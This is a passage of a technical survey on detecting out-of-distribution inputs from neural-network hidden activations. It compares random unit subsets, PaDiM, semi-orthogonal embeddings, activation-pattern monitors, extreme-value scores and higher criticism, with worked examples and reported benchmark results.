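The scores must be on the same scale to be combined. For this reason, *Class FeatureBagging*, an implementation in the ELKI data-mining toolkit, uses the same algorithm for every draw. It can combine the results by adding the scores or by breadth-first merging, which takes the top-ranked outlier from each detector, then the second-ranked, and so on. Breadth-first merging needs a whole dataset to rank, so a detector that scores inputs one at a time must add or average the scores. With the Mahalanobis distance, draws of k units each are already comparable, because the squared distance averages k over the reference inputs whichever units the draw contains.

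Averaging a marginal score over several draws is pointless, because the mean squared z-score approaches its value over all d units as draws are added, and that value takes little compute to calculate directly. For a joint score, B draws of k units require Bk² covariances instead of d². Ten draws of 100 from 1,000 units need 100,000 covariances, a tenth of the full matrix. If ten units are affected, the probability that all ten draws miss all of them is about 1 in 40,000, compared with 35% for a single draw.

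Lost relations between units are much harder to recover. A given pair of units has only a 9.5% chance of appearing together in at least one of ten draws. Raising this to 50% takes 70 draws and 700,000 covariances, which is most of the number in the full matrix. Averaging also weakens the evidence, because an anomaly that raises only one of ten scores raises the average by only a tenth as much. Taking the highest score instead would avoid this but would also raise the scores of ID inputs.

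Independent draws are also slightly wasteful, because ten draws of 100 units leave about 35% of the 1,000 units unused. Shuffling the units and cutting the list into ten blocks of 100 takes the same computation and uses every unit exactly once.

### PaDiM's random channels

The best-known use of a fixed random subset is in industrial inspection. *PaDiM* (Defard, Setkov and colleagues, 2020) detects defects in photographs of products using only photographs of flawless ones as training data. It uses ResNet-18, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, without retraining it. For each position in the image, it joins the channels of three layers (64, 128 and 256 channels) into a vector of 448 activations and fits a separate mean and covariance matrix. It then scores new images with the Mahalanobis distance. An image has thousands of positions, each with its own matrix, so the number of channels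 strongly affects memory and computation.

They compared two ways to shrink the matrices, keeping a random subset of channels and using principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the channels with the weighted mixtures that have the most variance. They tested both on MVTec AD, which has images of ten kinds of objects and five kinds of textures. The AUROC here measures how well the score separates defective from normal pixels. The per-region overlap (PRO) score gives small defects as much weight as large ones and counts only thresholds with a false positive rate of at most 30%.

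| Kept from 448 channels | Pixel AUROC | PRO |
|---|---|---|
| All 448 | 97.1% | 90.8% |
| 200 random channels | 97.0% | 90.5% |
| 200 principal components | 95.7% | 89.3% |
| 100 random channels | 96.7% | 90.5% |
| 100 principal components | 93.5% | 85.7% |

The results for random channels are averages over ten draws, and the average AUROC barely changed between draws. The reported PRO score for 100 random channels is probably a little too high, because the same table gives 89.4% for objects and 91.3% for textures, which average to 90.0% over the fifteen categories. Another table in the paper gives 90.1%. If so, the loss is about 0.7 points, not the 0.3 that Defard and colleagues report. Random channels still do much better than PCA.

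If the channels were independent, reducing their number from 448 to 100 would cut the separation by 53%. Converting the AUROCs with the Gaussian formula above gives an actual loss of roughly 3%. This suggests that the channels are highly redundant, or that defects disturb many of them at once.

The small number of reference images probably also helps. MVTec AD has about 240 training images per category, fewer than the 448 channels, so the covariance matrix over all channels isn't invertible until Defard and colleagues add 0.01 to its diagonal. The result for all 448 channels therefore depends partly on this constant and isn't a reliable upper limit for the subsets.

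Computing a separate Mahalanobis distance for each of the three layers and summing them gave an AUROC of 96.0% and a PRO score of 89.0%. This method uses all 448 channels but ignores correlations between layers. It did worse than scoring 100 random channels jointly, so on this task, modeling the correlations between layers helped more than including the other 348 channels.

The smaller matrices need little memory. PaDiM with 100 channels from ResNet-18 used 0.17 GB and took 0.23 seconds per image on a laptop processor. With 550 channels from a larger network, it used 3.8 GB and took 0.95 seconds. A nearest-neighbour method on that larger network took 7.1 seconds.

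### Random mixtures of channels

Six months later, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Semi-orthogonal Embedding for Efficient Unsupervised Anomaly Segmentation*, pointed out a flaw in random selection. If a network has redundant channels, a random set of 100 may repeat the same information. Their covariance matrix then has fewer than 100 usable directions, a problem the paper calls rank collapse. In two product categories, only about 80% of the variances along the matrix's principal directions exceeded 0.0001.

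Their alternative is to keep 100 random mixtures of all the channels. They fill a matrix with d rows and k columns with Gaussian random numbers, then adjust its columns so that each has length one and is at right angles to the others. This gives a semi-orthogonal matrix W. With activations x measured from their mean and a covariance matrix C, the squared distance becomes

D² = xᵀW (WᵀCW)⁻¹ Wᵀx

The matrix to invert is now k × k. Random selection is the special case in which each column of W has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. With general mixtures, all 100 directions remained usable in both categories.

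Mixing also makes the result depend less on the random draw. For independent standardised units, a random selection of 100 from 1,000 keeps 10% of the squared movement on average, and so do 100 random mixtures of all 1,000, so the average loss of separation is the same. But if the OOD input moves only ten units, all equally, the share kept has a standard deviation of 9.4 percentage points for a selection and 1.3 points for the mixtures. The mixtures vary less because each one includes every unit, so a shift in a few units affects all of them.

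On MVTec AD with ResNet-18, Kim, Kim and colleagues compared several ways of reducing the 448 channels:

| Kept from 448 channels | PRO |
|---|---|
| All 448 | 93.4% |
| 100 directions with the least variance | 93.3% |
| 100 semi-orthogonal mixtures | 92.4% |
| The 128 channels of the second layer | 91.5% |
| 100 random channels | 91.2% |
| 100 directions with the most variance | 89.3% |
| 100 Gaussian mixtures, not made orthogonal | 88.6% |

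These scores are higher than those of Defard and colleagues partly because the images were prepared differently. Over five random seeds, the standard deviation within a category averaged 0.9 points for random channels and 0.2 points for semi-orthogonal mixtures. The mixtures also scored higher than random channels on two datasets of surface defects, with a pixel AUROC of 96.0% compared with 94.5% on one and 98.1% compared with 95.6% on the other. The choice of method matters mainly for small subsets, since the differences were slight above about 200 dimensions.

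The directions with the least variance did almost as well as all 448 channels, while those with the most variance, which PCA keeps, did worse than random channels. This fits the heavy weight that the Mahalanobis distance gives to directions with little variance. With about 240 images and 448 channels, a typical category has around 200 directions with no variance, and a defect that moves the activations in one of those directions stands out. But finding these directions takes about as much computation as inverting the full matrix, so this choice saves no computation during fitting.

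Gaussian mixtures did 3.8 points worse than semi-orthogonal mixtures, although the two should score equally well in exact arithmetic. The orthogonal adjustment changes the columns of W but not the space they span, and the formula for D² gives the same distance for any columns that span the same space. The gap presumably comes from the constant added to the diagonal or from rounding errors. These may also explain part of the 1.2-point gap between random channels and semi-orthogonal mixtures.

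Inverting the matrices for 64 × 64 image positions took 1,465 seconds with 448 channels and 192 seconds with 100 dimensions. This speedup was less than eightfold, compared with the 90-fold speedup predicted by the cubic formula. For a larger network with about 1,800 channels, the full calculation ran out of memory on a 24 GB graphics card because the matrices alone take about 53 GB.

Mixtures require more computation than a fixed subset, because the detector has to read all d activations and multiply them by W. For 1,000 units and 100 mixtures, this takes 100,000 multiplications, and computing the distance takes another 10,000. The full Mahalanobis distance takes about a million, so mixtures reduce the work per input about ninefold, while selecting 100 units at random reduces it a hundredfold.

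Both papers tested how well a score locates small defects in photographs of familiar products. In their main comparisons, they reduced ResNet-18's 448 channels only to 100 or 200 dimensions. Neither result shows that a few hundred random units from a network of a hundred thousand units are enough to recognise an unfamiliar disease.

### Keeping the units with the most variance

An engineer can also use the reference set to choose units, rather than drawing them at random. *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2018) introduced a measure of how much an input's activations differ from those of the training data, in order to find useful test inputs for neural networks. One version of the measure is an ordinary joint anomaly score. It uses kernel density estimation, which estimates the density at a new activation vector by averaging small Gaussian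 bumps centred on the activation vectors of the training inputs. The score is minus the logarithm of this density. For classifiers, the estimate uses only the training inputs of the predicted class.

The computation grows with the number of units and the number of training inputs, so the method uses a single layer and drops every unit whose variance is below a threshold, on the reasoning that such units contribute little information to the density estimate.

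The filter also helps prevent crashes. *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022) explains that the standard software fails when it can't compute an accurate covariance matrix, which is likely with many units. Weiss and Tonella's version lets the user keep a chosen number of the highest-variance units and adds a small constant to the diagonal of the matrix. If the software still fails, the score is zero, which gives no information about the input.

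For OOD detection, a variance filter can remove the best evidence. A ReLU unit that outputs zero for every reference input has no variance, so the filter drops it. If an OOD input activates this unit, the detector misses a response that no reference input produced. A random subset might include the unit. The filter also depends on scale, because a unit with outputs ten times as large as another's has a hundred times the variance, even if both carry the same information.

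The results for low-variance directions on MVTec AD are also indirect evidence against the filter. The evidence is indirect because a direction combines many units, and two high-variance units that always rise and fall together can form a direction with almost no variance, so removing low-variance units isn't the same as removing low-variance directions. Neither Kim, Feldt and Yoo nor Weiss and Tonella report a comparison with random units.

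Using fewer units does save memory. Another version of surprise adequacy compares an input's distance to the nearest training input of the predicted class with the distance from that training input to the nearest one of another class. Weiss and Tonella calculate that with 1,600 units and 60,000 training inputs, a parallel implementation can need up to 98 GB of memory. With 100 units, it would need about 6 GB. Sampling the training inputs also saves memory, and the results were still acceptable. A version based on the Mahalanobis distance needs only a covariance matrix. Weiss and Tonella consider a subset of units often unnecessary for this version, because one layer usually has few enough units.

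Across their four case studies, DeepGini, a simple score computed from the softmax output, found misclassified inputs better than the surprise and neuron-coverage methods. Softmax confidence did as well as DeepGini. These results don't settle which score detects OOD inputs best, because a misclassified input need not be OOD.

### Activation-pattern monitors and important neurons

Some detectors must limit the number of units because of how they store the reference set. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, record only whether each ReLU unit is on (positive) or off (zero). For every class, they store the on-off patterns of all correctly classified training images. The monitor raises a warning if a new image produces a pattern that isn't stored for its predicted class.

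Requiring an exact match is strict, so the monitor can also accept patterns that differ from a stored one in up to γ units. If the stored pattern is 001 and γ is 1, it also accepts 101, 011 and 000. The monitor stores the patterns in a binary decision diagram, a graph that checks one unit at a time and merges identical branches. Looking up a pattern takes at most one step per unit, however many patterns the diagram contains. But these diagrams can become unmanageably large, and Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka put the practical limit at around 200 units.

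For larger layers, they keep the units that matter most to the predicted class. They measure this with the gradient, which is the rate at which the class's logit changes with the unit's activation. In the penultimate layer, the gradient is the weight that connects the unit to the logit.

They tried this on a classifier of German traffic signs, building a monitor only for stop signs. The monitored layer had 84 units, well below the limit, and they kept 25% of them. Here the selection served instead to make the monitor less strict, since each stored pattern accepts any combination of values for the other 63 units.

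Even so, with exact matching, the monitor flagged 32.9% of ordinary validation images. With γ = 3, it flagged 4.6%, and the network had misclassified 54.5% of those, compared with 3.3% of validation images overall. In a second experiment, the monitor covered all 40 units in a layer of a digit classifier. With γ = 2, it flagged 0.6% of images, and the classifier had misclassified 31.7% of those. These tests measure how well the monitor finds mistakes on familiar data. They include no OOD images and no monitor with 21 random units, so they can't show whether the gradient helps with OOD detection.

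Selecting units by gradient may not detect OOD inputs better than selecting them at random. The gradient favours units that strongly affect the logits, but confidence scores already use those units. The OOD inputs that confidence scores miss may differ from the training data mainly in other units. A random subset includes both kinds, so it could complement softmax confidence better, even if the gradient is better for predicting mistakes.

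### Voting over critical paths

The more recent *Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines several subsets with a search. Each subset is a path with one unit from every layer, and for each class, 21 paths vote on whether an input is normal. A path through a 16-layer network has about 16 units, so 21 paths contain at most about 340 units.

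Zhao and colleagues cite Ho's random subspace method, but they choose their final subsets by search. Each path starts with random units. The algorithm then replaces one unit at a time and keeps the change if the path detects more anomalies from a labelled set while still accepting 95% of normal inputs. It tries 5,000 replacements per path. To score a path, it fits a boundary around the training activations using support vector domain description, which looks for the smallest sphere that encloses most of the data.

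This search needs OOD examples, and some of them come from datasets that are also used in the final test. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues chose the paths using TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, and then reported results on the same dataset. The normal images for the search also come from a test set. Images of house numbers are a fairer test because the search did not use them. On these, the detector reached an AUROC of 97.8% with one network and 98.0% with another.

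One of their comparisons comes close to a test of random subsets. They took two existing methods that use the training data to identify units important for each class, drew 21 random paths from those units, and applied the same boundaries and voting. These paths involved no search with labelled anomalies. The table gives the AUROC for networks trained on CIFAR-10, with the results of the two methods as a range:

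| Network and OOD dataset | Random paths through important units | Searched paths |
|---|---|---|
| VGG, TinyImageNet | 95.8–95.9% | 99.3% |
| VGG, house numbers | 94.7–95.4% | 97.8% |
| ResNet, TinyImageNet | 97.7–97.8% | 99.8% |
| ResNet, house numbers | 97.2–97.3% | 98.0% |

Random paths were already good detectors. The search added 2.0 to 3.6 points on the dataset that guided it, but only 0.7 to 3.1 points on house numbers. A completely random choice of units might do worse, since the two methods had already narrowed down the units. When Zhao and colleagues compared single paths, the searched ones were clearly better than the best random starting path for most OOD and adversarial inputs, but often no better for random noise.

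Accuracy rose sharply as the number of voting paths increased from one to three, then more slowly, and was stable by 21. As the variance formula suggests, voting helped more when the paths' scores were less correlated. It improved detection a lot for one kind of adversarial attack on a digit classifier, where the scores were only weakly correlated, and less for another attack, where the correlations were higher.

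The search is also slow. Making 5,000 replacements took from 1.6 hours for a small digit classifier to 8.5 hours for a deeper network with more training images, and the algorithm repeats the search for each of the 21 paths. Drawing random units takes practically no time, so an engineer could use the same computation for a larger random subset or more draws.

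## Choosing the units with the most extreme standardised activations

A fixed random subset detects a sparse shift only if it includes the affected units. Extreme selection avoids this risk by choosing the units after the input arrives. The detector standardises the activations of all N units and ranks the units by absolute z-score. It keeps either the top k units or every unit above a cutoff c, then computes an anomaly score from them.

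### Maximum, top-k sum and exceedance count

The maximum is the largest absolute z-score of any unit. The top-k sum adds the squared z-scores of the k most extreme units, so it ranks inputs in the same order as the maximum when k is 1 and equals the sum of squares over all units when k is N. The exceedance count is the number of units whose absolute z-score is above c. *RangeAD* uses a similar count, but with a separate quantile range for each unit instead of one cutoff in standard deviations.

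In the earlier example of six units with z-scores of 0.2, −0.5, 3.8, 0.1, −2.9 and 0.4, the maximum is 3.8, the top-2 sum is 22.9, and the exceedance count for a cutoff of 2.5 is 2. If the third z-score were 30, the maximum would be 30 and the top-2 sum 908, but the count would still be 2. The count is the safest of the three when some units have unreliable standard deviations, but it doesn't measure how far a unit exceeds the cutoff.

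### Selection bias

The largest of many z-scores is large even for an ordinary ID input. If the units are independent and Gaussian, the median of the largest absolute z-score grows with the number of units:

| Number of units | Typical largest absolute z-score on an ID input |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.4 |
| 100,000 | 4.5 |

With 1,000 units, 93% of ID inputs have at least one unit more than 3 standard deviations from its mean, so a rule that flags any such input would be useless.

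The top-k sum has the same bias. The ten most extreme of 1,000 units have a mean squared z-score of about 8.4 on an ID input, whereas ten units chosen in advance average 1, with a 95th percentile of 1.8. A threshold based on units chosen in advance would therefore flag practically every ID input.

To correct for this, the detector applies the same selection to each held-out ID input before the engineer sets the threshold. If the detector also tries several values of k and keeps the most anomalous result, calibration must include that step too.

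Using held-out inputs matters more here than when averaging over all units. If a unit's mean and standard deviation are estimated from M inputs, none of those inputs can be more than (M − 1)/√M standard deviations from the mean, which is 9.9 for M = 100. This limit doesn't apply to a new input, so its largest z-score can be much higher.

Calibration on held-out data makes the false-alarm rate correct even if the units are correlated or far from Gaussian, but the detector can still miss OOD inputs if some units occasionally take extreme values on ID inputs. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 units each independently reach a z-score of 10 on 1% of ID inputs. About 63% of ID inputs then have a maximum of at least 10, so the calibrated threshold is too high to detect an OOD input that moves several other units by 5 standard deviations. Ranking units by empirical p-value instead of z-score reduces this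 problem, because the p-value measures how rare a value is for that unit in the reference set.

### A sparse and a dense shift in 1,000 units

Assume 1,000 independent Gaussian units with known means and standard deviations, and OOD inputs that change only the means. If one OOD input shifts ten units by 3 standard deviations each and another shifts all 1,000 by 0.3, the squared shifts add up to 90 in both cases.

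For an ID input, the sum of squares averages 1,000 and has a standard deviation of √2,000, or 44.7. Each OOD input raises the average by 90, giving a separation of 90/44.7 = 2.0.

Another possible score is the number of units, out of 1,000, that are beyond 3 standard deviations. On an ID input, each unit exceeds this cutoff with a probability of 0.27%, so the count has a mean of 2.7 and a standard deviation of 1.64. A unit with a shift of 3 exceeds the cutoff half the time, so ten such units add about 5 to the count, for a separation of 3.0. If all 1,000 units have a shift of 0.3, the probability for each rises only to 0.395%, which adds 1.25 to the count, for a separation of 0.8.

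The cutoff matters a great deal, as the separations show:

| Score | Ten units shift by 3 | All units shift by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Count beyond 1 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Count beyond 2 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Count beyond 3 | 3.0 | 0.8 |

The maximum is far from Gaussian, so detection rates are a better basis for comparison than separation. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the maximum has a threshold of 4.05 and detects 81% of the sparse shifts and 9% of the dense ones. The sum of squares detects 62% of each. The count takes only whole values, so its closest false-alarm rate is about 6%, at which it detects 83% of the sparse shifts and 21% of the dense ones. Compared with the sum of squares, choosing extreme units therefore improves detection of sparse shifts but makes detection of dense shifts much worse.

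Correlations between the units reduce all these separations, but they affect the count beyond 3 less than the sum of squares, because a weak correlation has little effect on how often two units are extreme at the same time. If every pair of units has a correlation of 0.1, the separation for the count falls from 3.0 to 2.0 under the sparse shift and from 0.8 to 0.5 under the dense shift. The separation for the sum of squares falls from 2.0 to 0.6 under the sparse shift, and also to 0.6 under the dense shift. In this simple model, correlation therefore favours extreme selection.

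### Higher criticism

The best cutoff depends on how many units the OOD input shifts and by how much, which nobody knows in advance. *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) analyses a statistic that adapts to both.

The name comes from the statistician John Tukey. He told a story about a young psychologist who ran 250 significance tests and was proud that 11 of them were significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed testing the whole collection by comparing the share of significant results with the share expected by chance:

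HC(α) = √n · (share of p-values at or below α − α) / √(α(1 − α))

For the psychologist, HC(0.05) is √250 × (0.044 − 0.05) / 0.218, or −0.4, so there is no sign of a real effect. When each test is on a hidden unit and α is 0.0027, we get HC(α) by counting the units with activations more than 3 standard deviations from their means, subtracting the expected count, and dividing by the count's standard deviation. With 1,000 units, a count of 8 gives (8 − 2.7) / 1.64 = 3.2.

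Higher criticism takes the maximum of HC(α) over α from zero up to some limit. To find this maximum, the detector sorts the p-values and evaluates the formula at each one, which takes only one pass through the sorted list. Like higher criticism, subset scanning adapts its cutoff to each input.

Donoho and Jin study n independent Gaussian tests, a fraction n^(−β) of which have their means shifted by √(2r log n). Here β (between ½ and 1) sets how sparse the shifts are, and r (between 0 and 1) sets how strong they are. With 1,000 units, about 32 are affected when β = ½ and about 6 when β = ¾.

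As n grows, there is a sharp boundary between shifts that some test can detect almost without error and shifts that no test can. A shift is detectable if r exceeds

- β − ½, for β between ½ and ¾
- (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between ¾ and 1

Donoho and Jin prove that higher criticism succeeds everywhere above this boundary and does not require β or r as inputs. For every β, the maximum succeeds only if r exceeds the second formula, so it is as good as higher criticism only for very sparse shifts. Fisher's method, which adds the logarithms of all the p-values, fails throughout this range because the few affected tests change the total too little to be detected. The same boundary holds if the shifts can be positive or negative.

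The most informative cutoff is often well above the size of the shift. In one of their simulations, 1,000 out of a million tests have a shift of 2.04. A cutoff of 2.04 includes half the affected tests but also more than 20,000 unaffected ones, and the separation is 3.4. Raising the cutoff to 4.08 leaves only about 21 affected tests and about 22 unaffected ones, and increases the separation to 4.4.

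Higher criticism has its own selection bias, since it reports the most anomalous of many cutoffs. The smallest p-value is the main source of the problem. Even when nothing is anomalous, its term in the formula exceeds 10 about 1% of the time, whereas a standard Gaussian variable would almost never do so. Donoho and Jin therefore recommend ignoring p-values below 1/n, which improved the statistic in samples of moderate size.

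These results are only a guide for hidden units. They hold in the limit of very large n, and convergence can be slow. For one weak but theoretically detectable shift, Donoho and Jin calculate that even ten billion tests would not raise the expected count above the usual noise. The p-values for hidden units must also be estimated, and a reference set of 1,000 inputs can't resolve p-values much below 0.001, whereas the far tail of 100,000 units begins near 0.00001. Hidden units are also not independent, and *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014), a later review, cites separate work on strong dependence and on correlated noise.

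### What extreme selection saves

Selecting the most extreme units does not reduce computation for a marginal score, because the detector has to standardise every unit before it can rank them. Its benefit is better detection of shifts that affect only a few units.

When the subset changes with each input, a joint score needs the full covariance matrix and a new inversion every time. If the detector keeps 100 of 131,072 units, each inversion takes only about a million operations, so the main problem is storing the 69 GB matrix.

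An engineer can store the reference activations instead of the full covariance matrix. For 1,000 reference inputs, the activations take up 0.5 GB. For each input, the detector then computes the covariances of the 100 selected units, which takes about ten million operations. A thousand reference inputs are also enough to make this 100 × 100 covariance matrix invertible, though far too few for the full one.

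The distance over the selected units no longer averages k on ID inputs, because those units are chosen for their large z-scores. This selection also misses unusual combinations of moderate activations, since units with z-scores of 2 and −2 are unlikely to be among the 100 most extreme of 131,072.

### Taking the extremes of a random pool

A hybrid method draws a fixed random pool of m units, then selects the most extreme units in that pool for each input. The detector reads only m units and stores only an m × m covariance matrix, which takes 4 MB for a pool of 1,000 units. Selecting 50 units from the pool and inverting their covariance takes about 125,000 operations, compared with about a million for the Mahalanobis distance over the whole pool.

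A smaller pool has less selection bias, so the threshold is lower, but this doesn't make up for the affected units left out. For the earlier sparse shift of ten units in 1,000, the maximum over a random pool performs as follows at a false-alarm rate of 5%, averaged over possible draws:

| Units in the pool | Threshold | Sparse shifts detected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.47 | 31% |
| 500 | 3.88 | 65% |
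| All 1,000 | 4.05 | 81% |

Detection in a larger network depends on whether the number of affected units grows with the network's size. If an OOD input shifts 1% of 100,000 units by 3 standard deviations, a pool of 1,000 contains about ten of them, and the maximum over the pool detects 78% of such inputs. If the input shifts only ten of the 100,000 units, the pool usually contains none of them, and the maximum detects 6% of inputs, barely above the false-alarm rate. The maximum over all 100,000 units detects more, but still only 24%, because its threshold rises to 5.02 standard deviations.

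The hybrid is therefore useful mainly when reading every unit is too slow or when the score is joint. For a marginal score, taking the extremes of all the units is usually better, since it takes little extra computation. These figures assume independent Gaussian units. None of the detectors described below uses a random pool.

### Detectors that use extreme activations

Manohar-Alers, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Using Anomaly Feature Vectors for Detecting, Classifying and Warning of Outlier Adversarial Examples*, come closest to counting extreme z-scores. They take 40,960 values from one layer of an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and standardise each with the mean and standard deviation of its channel. A value is low if it is at least one standard deviation below the mean, high if it is at least one above, and middle otherwise. They count the values in each group and sum their z-scores,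 then combine these counts and sums with histograms, statistical tests and other summaries into an anomaly feature vector of 176 numbers.

A second neural network uses this vector to classify the image as clean or adversarial. Manohar-Alers and colleagues trained it on vectors from clean images and from images altered by 11 kinds of attack. On test images, it correctly classified 96% of the adversarial images and 93% of the clean ones. On CIFAR-100, without further tuning, it correctly classified 88% and 79%, respectively.

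This is weak evidence for extreme selection in OOD detection. The second network was trained and tested on the same kinds of attack, and the experiment included no natural OOD images. A cutoff of one standard deviation is also not very extreme, since about 13,000 of 40,960 Gaussian values would lie beyond it. Manohar-Alers and colleagues report that the sum of the absolute z-scores alone separated clean images from adversarial ones well. The attacks may therefore have caused a dense shift, for which selecting a few extreme units would be the wrong choice.

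*Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Cinà, 2024) uses a much higher cutoff. The cutoff τ is 1.1 times the 99.9th percentile (for tabular data) or the 99.999th percentile (for images) of the penultimate-layer activations on held-out ID data. For each input, the detector squares the amount by which each activation exceeds τ, sums the squares, and adds the square root of the sum to an existing anomaly score. Few ID activations exceed τ, so selecting extreme activations barely raises the scores of most ID inputs.

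The activations are not standardised, and τ is the same for every unit. If τ is 5, a unit that normally outputs 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05 can reach 4 without contributing anything, although its z-score would be 78.

The method targets OOD inputs that make the classifier too confident. Azizmalayeri and colleagues prove that if scaling up an input drives the softmax probability of one class to 1, at least one penultimate activation must grow without limit. The last layer is linear with fixed weights, so bounded activations can only produce bounded logits.

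As intended, the extra term gave its largest gain on extreme inputs. For a network trained on intensive-care records, with OOD inputs created by multiplying one variable by 1,000, it raised the AUROC of softmax confidence from 13.2% to 93.6%. The Mahalanobis distance reached 93.6% without the term. For natural OOD images, the benefit depended on the network. The AUROC rose from 77.5% to 89.9% for a simple fully connected classifier of handwritten digits, but only from 88.4% to 88.7% for a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Azizmalayeri and colleagues also found only marginal gains with a transformer on tabular data.

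*COMBOOD* records the largest and smallest values entering each activation layer, such as a ReLU, transforms them to make their distributions more symmetric, and standardises the results. A network with r activation layers therefore gives 2r numbers, regardless of how many units it has. The detector computes a Mahalanobis distance over these numbers.

Standardising after selection solves two problems. The reference mean for a layer's maximum is the average maximum on ID images, so it already includes the selection bias. The covariance matrix always describes the same 2r numbers, even though a different unit may supply the maximum for each image, so the detector inverts it only once. However, units with naturally large outputs usually supply the extremes, so the detector misses abnormal responses from units with small outputs.

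The complete method adds a nearest-neighbour score from the penultimate layer. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the OOD datasets in each group:

| Training data and OOD group | Extremes alone | Nearest neighbours alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 84.8% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| CIFAR-10, far | 90.5% | 93.0% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100, near | 70.8% | 80.2% | 78.8% |
| CIFAR-100, far | 79.5% | 82.4% | 85.9% |
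| ImageNet, near | 62.8% | 80.8% | 81.4% |
| ImageNet, far | 88.2% | 98.0% | 98.4% |

Used alone, the extreme activations did worse than nearest neighbours in every group, especially on near-OOD images. Their performance also varied widely, reaching 98.8% on house numbers but 60.4% on handwritten digits with the network trained on CIFAR-100. Adding them helped in five of the six groups, so they contain information that the penultimate layer lacks.

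### Why large raw activations can signal familiarity

Several other methods use large raw activations without asking whether each is unusual for its unit. They disagree about what a large activation means.

*ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) treats extreme activations as a source of error. It reports that units in the penultimate layer of an ImageNet classifier had similar average activations on ID images, but that some had very high ones on OOD images. These high activations raise the logits and make the classifier too confident. ReAct therefore caps every activation at the 90th percentile of ID activations before computing the energy score.

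Suppose an ID image gives four units activations of 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, and an OOD image gives 0.1, 0.2, 3.0 and 0.1. If all four units have equal weight in a logit, the OOD image has the higher total, 3.4 compared with 3.2. Capping each activation at 1 reduces the OOD total to 1.4 and leaves the ID total unchanged.

On four OOD datasets, capping reduced the average FPR95 of the energy score from 58.4% to 31.4%. The cap must not be too high or too low. The FPR95 was 44.6% with a cap at the 99th percentile and 74.6% with one at the 65th. These results support the idea that some OOD inputs produce spikes, but ReAct removes the spikes instead of scoring them. Azizmalayeri and colleagues object that this may discard useful information.

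ASH (activation shaping) seems to do the opposite. For each input, it sets the smallest activations in the penultimate layer to zero and multiplies the rest by e^r, where r is the sum of all activations divided by the sum of those it keeps. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling for Training-Time and Post-hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection Enhancement*, examined the two steps separately and concluded that only the multiplication helps. Their method, SCALE, multiplies every activation by the same factor and sets none to zero.

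Suppose, for example, that an ID input has activations of 3, 3, 2 and 2, an OOD input has 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the larger half count as strong. For the ID input, r is 10/6 = 1.67 and the scaling factor is 5.3. For the OOD input, r is 5/4 = 1.25 and the scaling factor is 3.5. Scaling therefore amplifies the ID input more, which raises the ratio of their totals from 2 to 3. Pruning alone removes 40% of the ID total but only 20% of the OOD total, which lowers the ratio from 2 to 1.5.

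Xu and colleagues prove a version of this result for activations that follow a Gaussian with negative values set to zero, provided the ratio of mean to standard deviation is higher for ID inputs than for OOD inputs. On ImageNet, the AUROC fell steadily as they pruned more activations without scaling, but rose up to about the 85th percentile when they scaled without pruning.

This finding doesn't rule out selecting the units with the most extreme z-scores. SCALE and ASH modify the energy score, in which moderate activations are evidence that an input is familiar, so removing them weakens that evidence. A z-score near zero, by contrast, provides little evidence either way if the shift is sparse. If the shift is dense, discarding moderate z-scores harms detection, as in the example with 1,000 units.

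Two other methods treat strong responses as a sign of familiarity. During training, a channel learns to respond to some pattern in the training images, such as an ear or a wheel. An ID image often contains the pattern and produces a strong response in one part of the channel's map, whereas an OOD image may produce only weak responses across the map.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Neural Activation Prior* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures this with the ratio of the maximum to the mean in each channel's map. The method adds 1 to the mean to avoid dividing by zero, squares the ratio, and averages it over the channels. For a map of four pixels, (4, 0, 0, 0) scores 4 and (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 0.25, although the usual averaging would give 1 for both.

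Multiplying this score by the energy score, each raised to a suitable power, reduced the average FPR95 of a small ImageNet classifier from 62.4% to 34.1%. The FPR95 fell most for images of textures, from 58.1% to 11.7%, perhaps because a texture covers the whole image and rarely causes one strong local response. Combining the ratio with ReAct reduced the FPR95 from 45.0% to 31.5%, so the two methods capture different information. Wan and colleagues adapted the score to a vision transformer by using the largest attention weight in its last block, which reduced the FPR95 of the energy score from 67.4% to 59.9%.

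*CORES* (Tang, Hou and colleagues, 2024) uses the largest positive and the most negative response in each channel's map. It measures how far these responses lie beyond two thresholds and how many channels exceed them, then multiplies the results. A high score indicates an ID input. The thresholds come from random-noise images, so the method needs no reference set.

CORES also selects channels, but uses the network's weights instead of z-scores. It starts from the classes with the highest and lowest logits, finds the 20% of channels with the strongest connections to each, and traces those connections back through several layers. The input therefore affects the subset only by determining these two classes. An engineer could compute the channels for each class in advance, which would avoid sorting activations at deployment.

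With a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, CORES had an average FPR95 of 5.1% across five OOD datasets, compared with 33.2% for energy and 25.1% for the next best method. On near-OOD images from CIFAR-100, it had an FPR95 of 47.4%, only slightly better than the 50.3% for energy. Tang and colleagues found that selecting channels clearly reduced the overlap between ID and OOD scores, but they did not compare their selection with the same number of randomly chosen channels.

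Absolute z-scores don't require an assumption about which direction indicates an OOD input, but with ReLU they detect excessive responses much better than missing ones. ReLU activations can't fall below zero, so a unit with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 can't have a z-score below −2, but its z-score has no upper limit. An OOD input that merely fails to activate the usual units therefore produces many moderate z-scores (a dense shift), and selecting only the most extreme units is likely to miss it.

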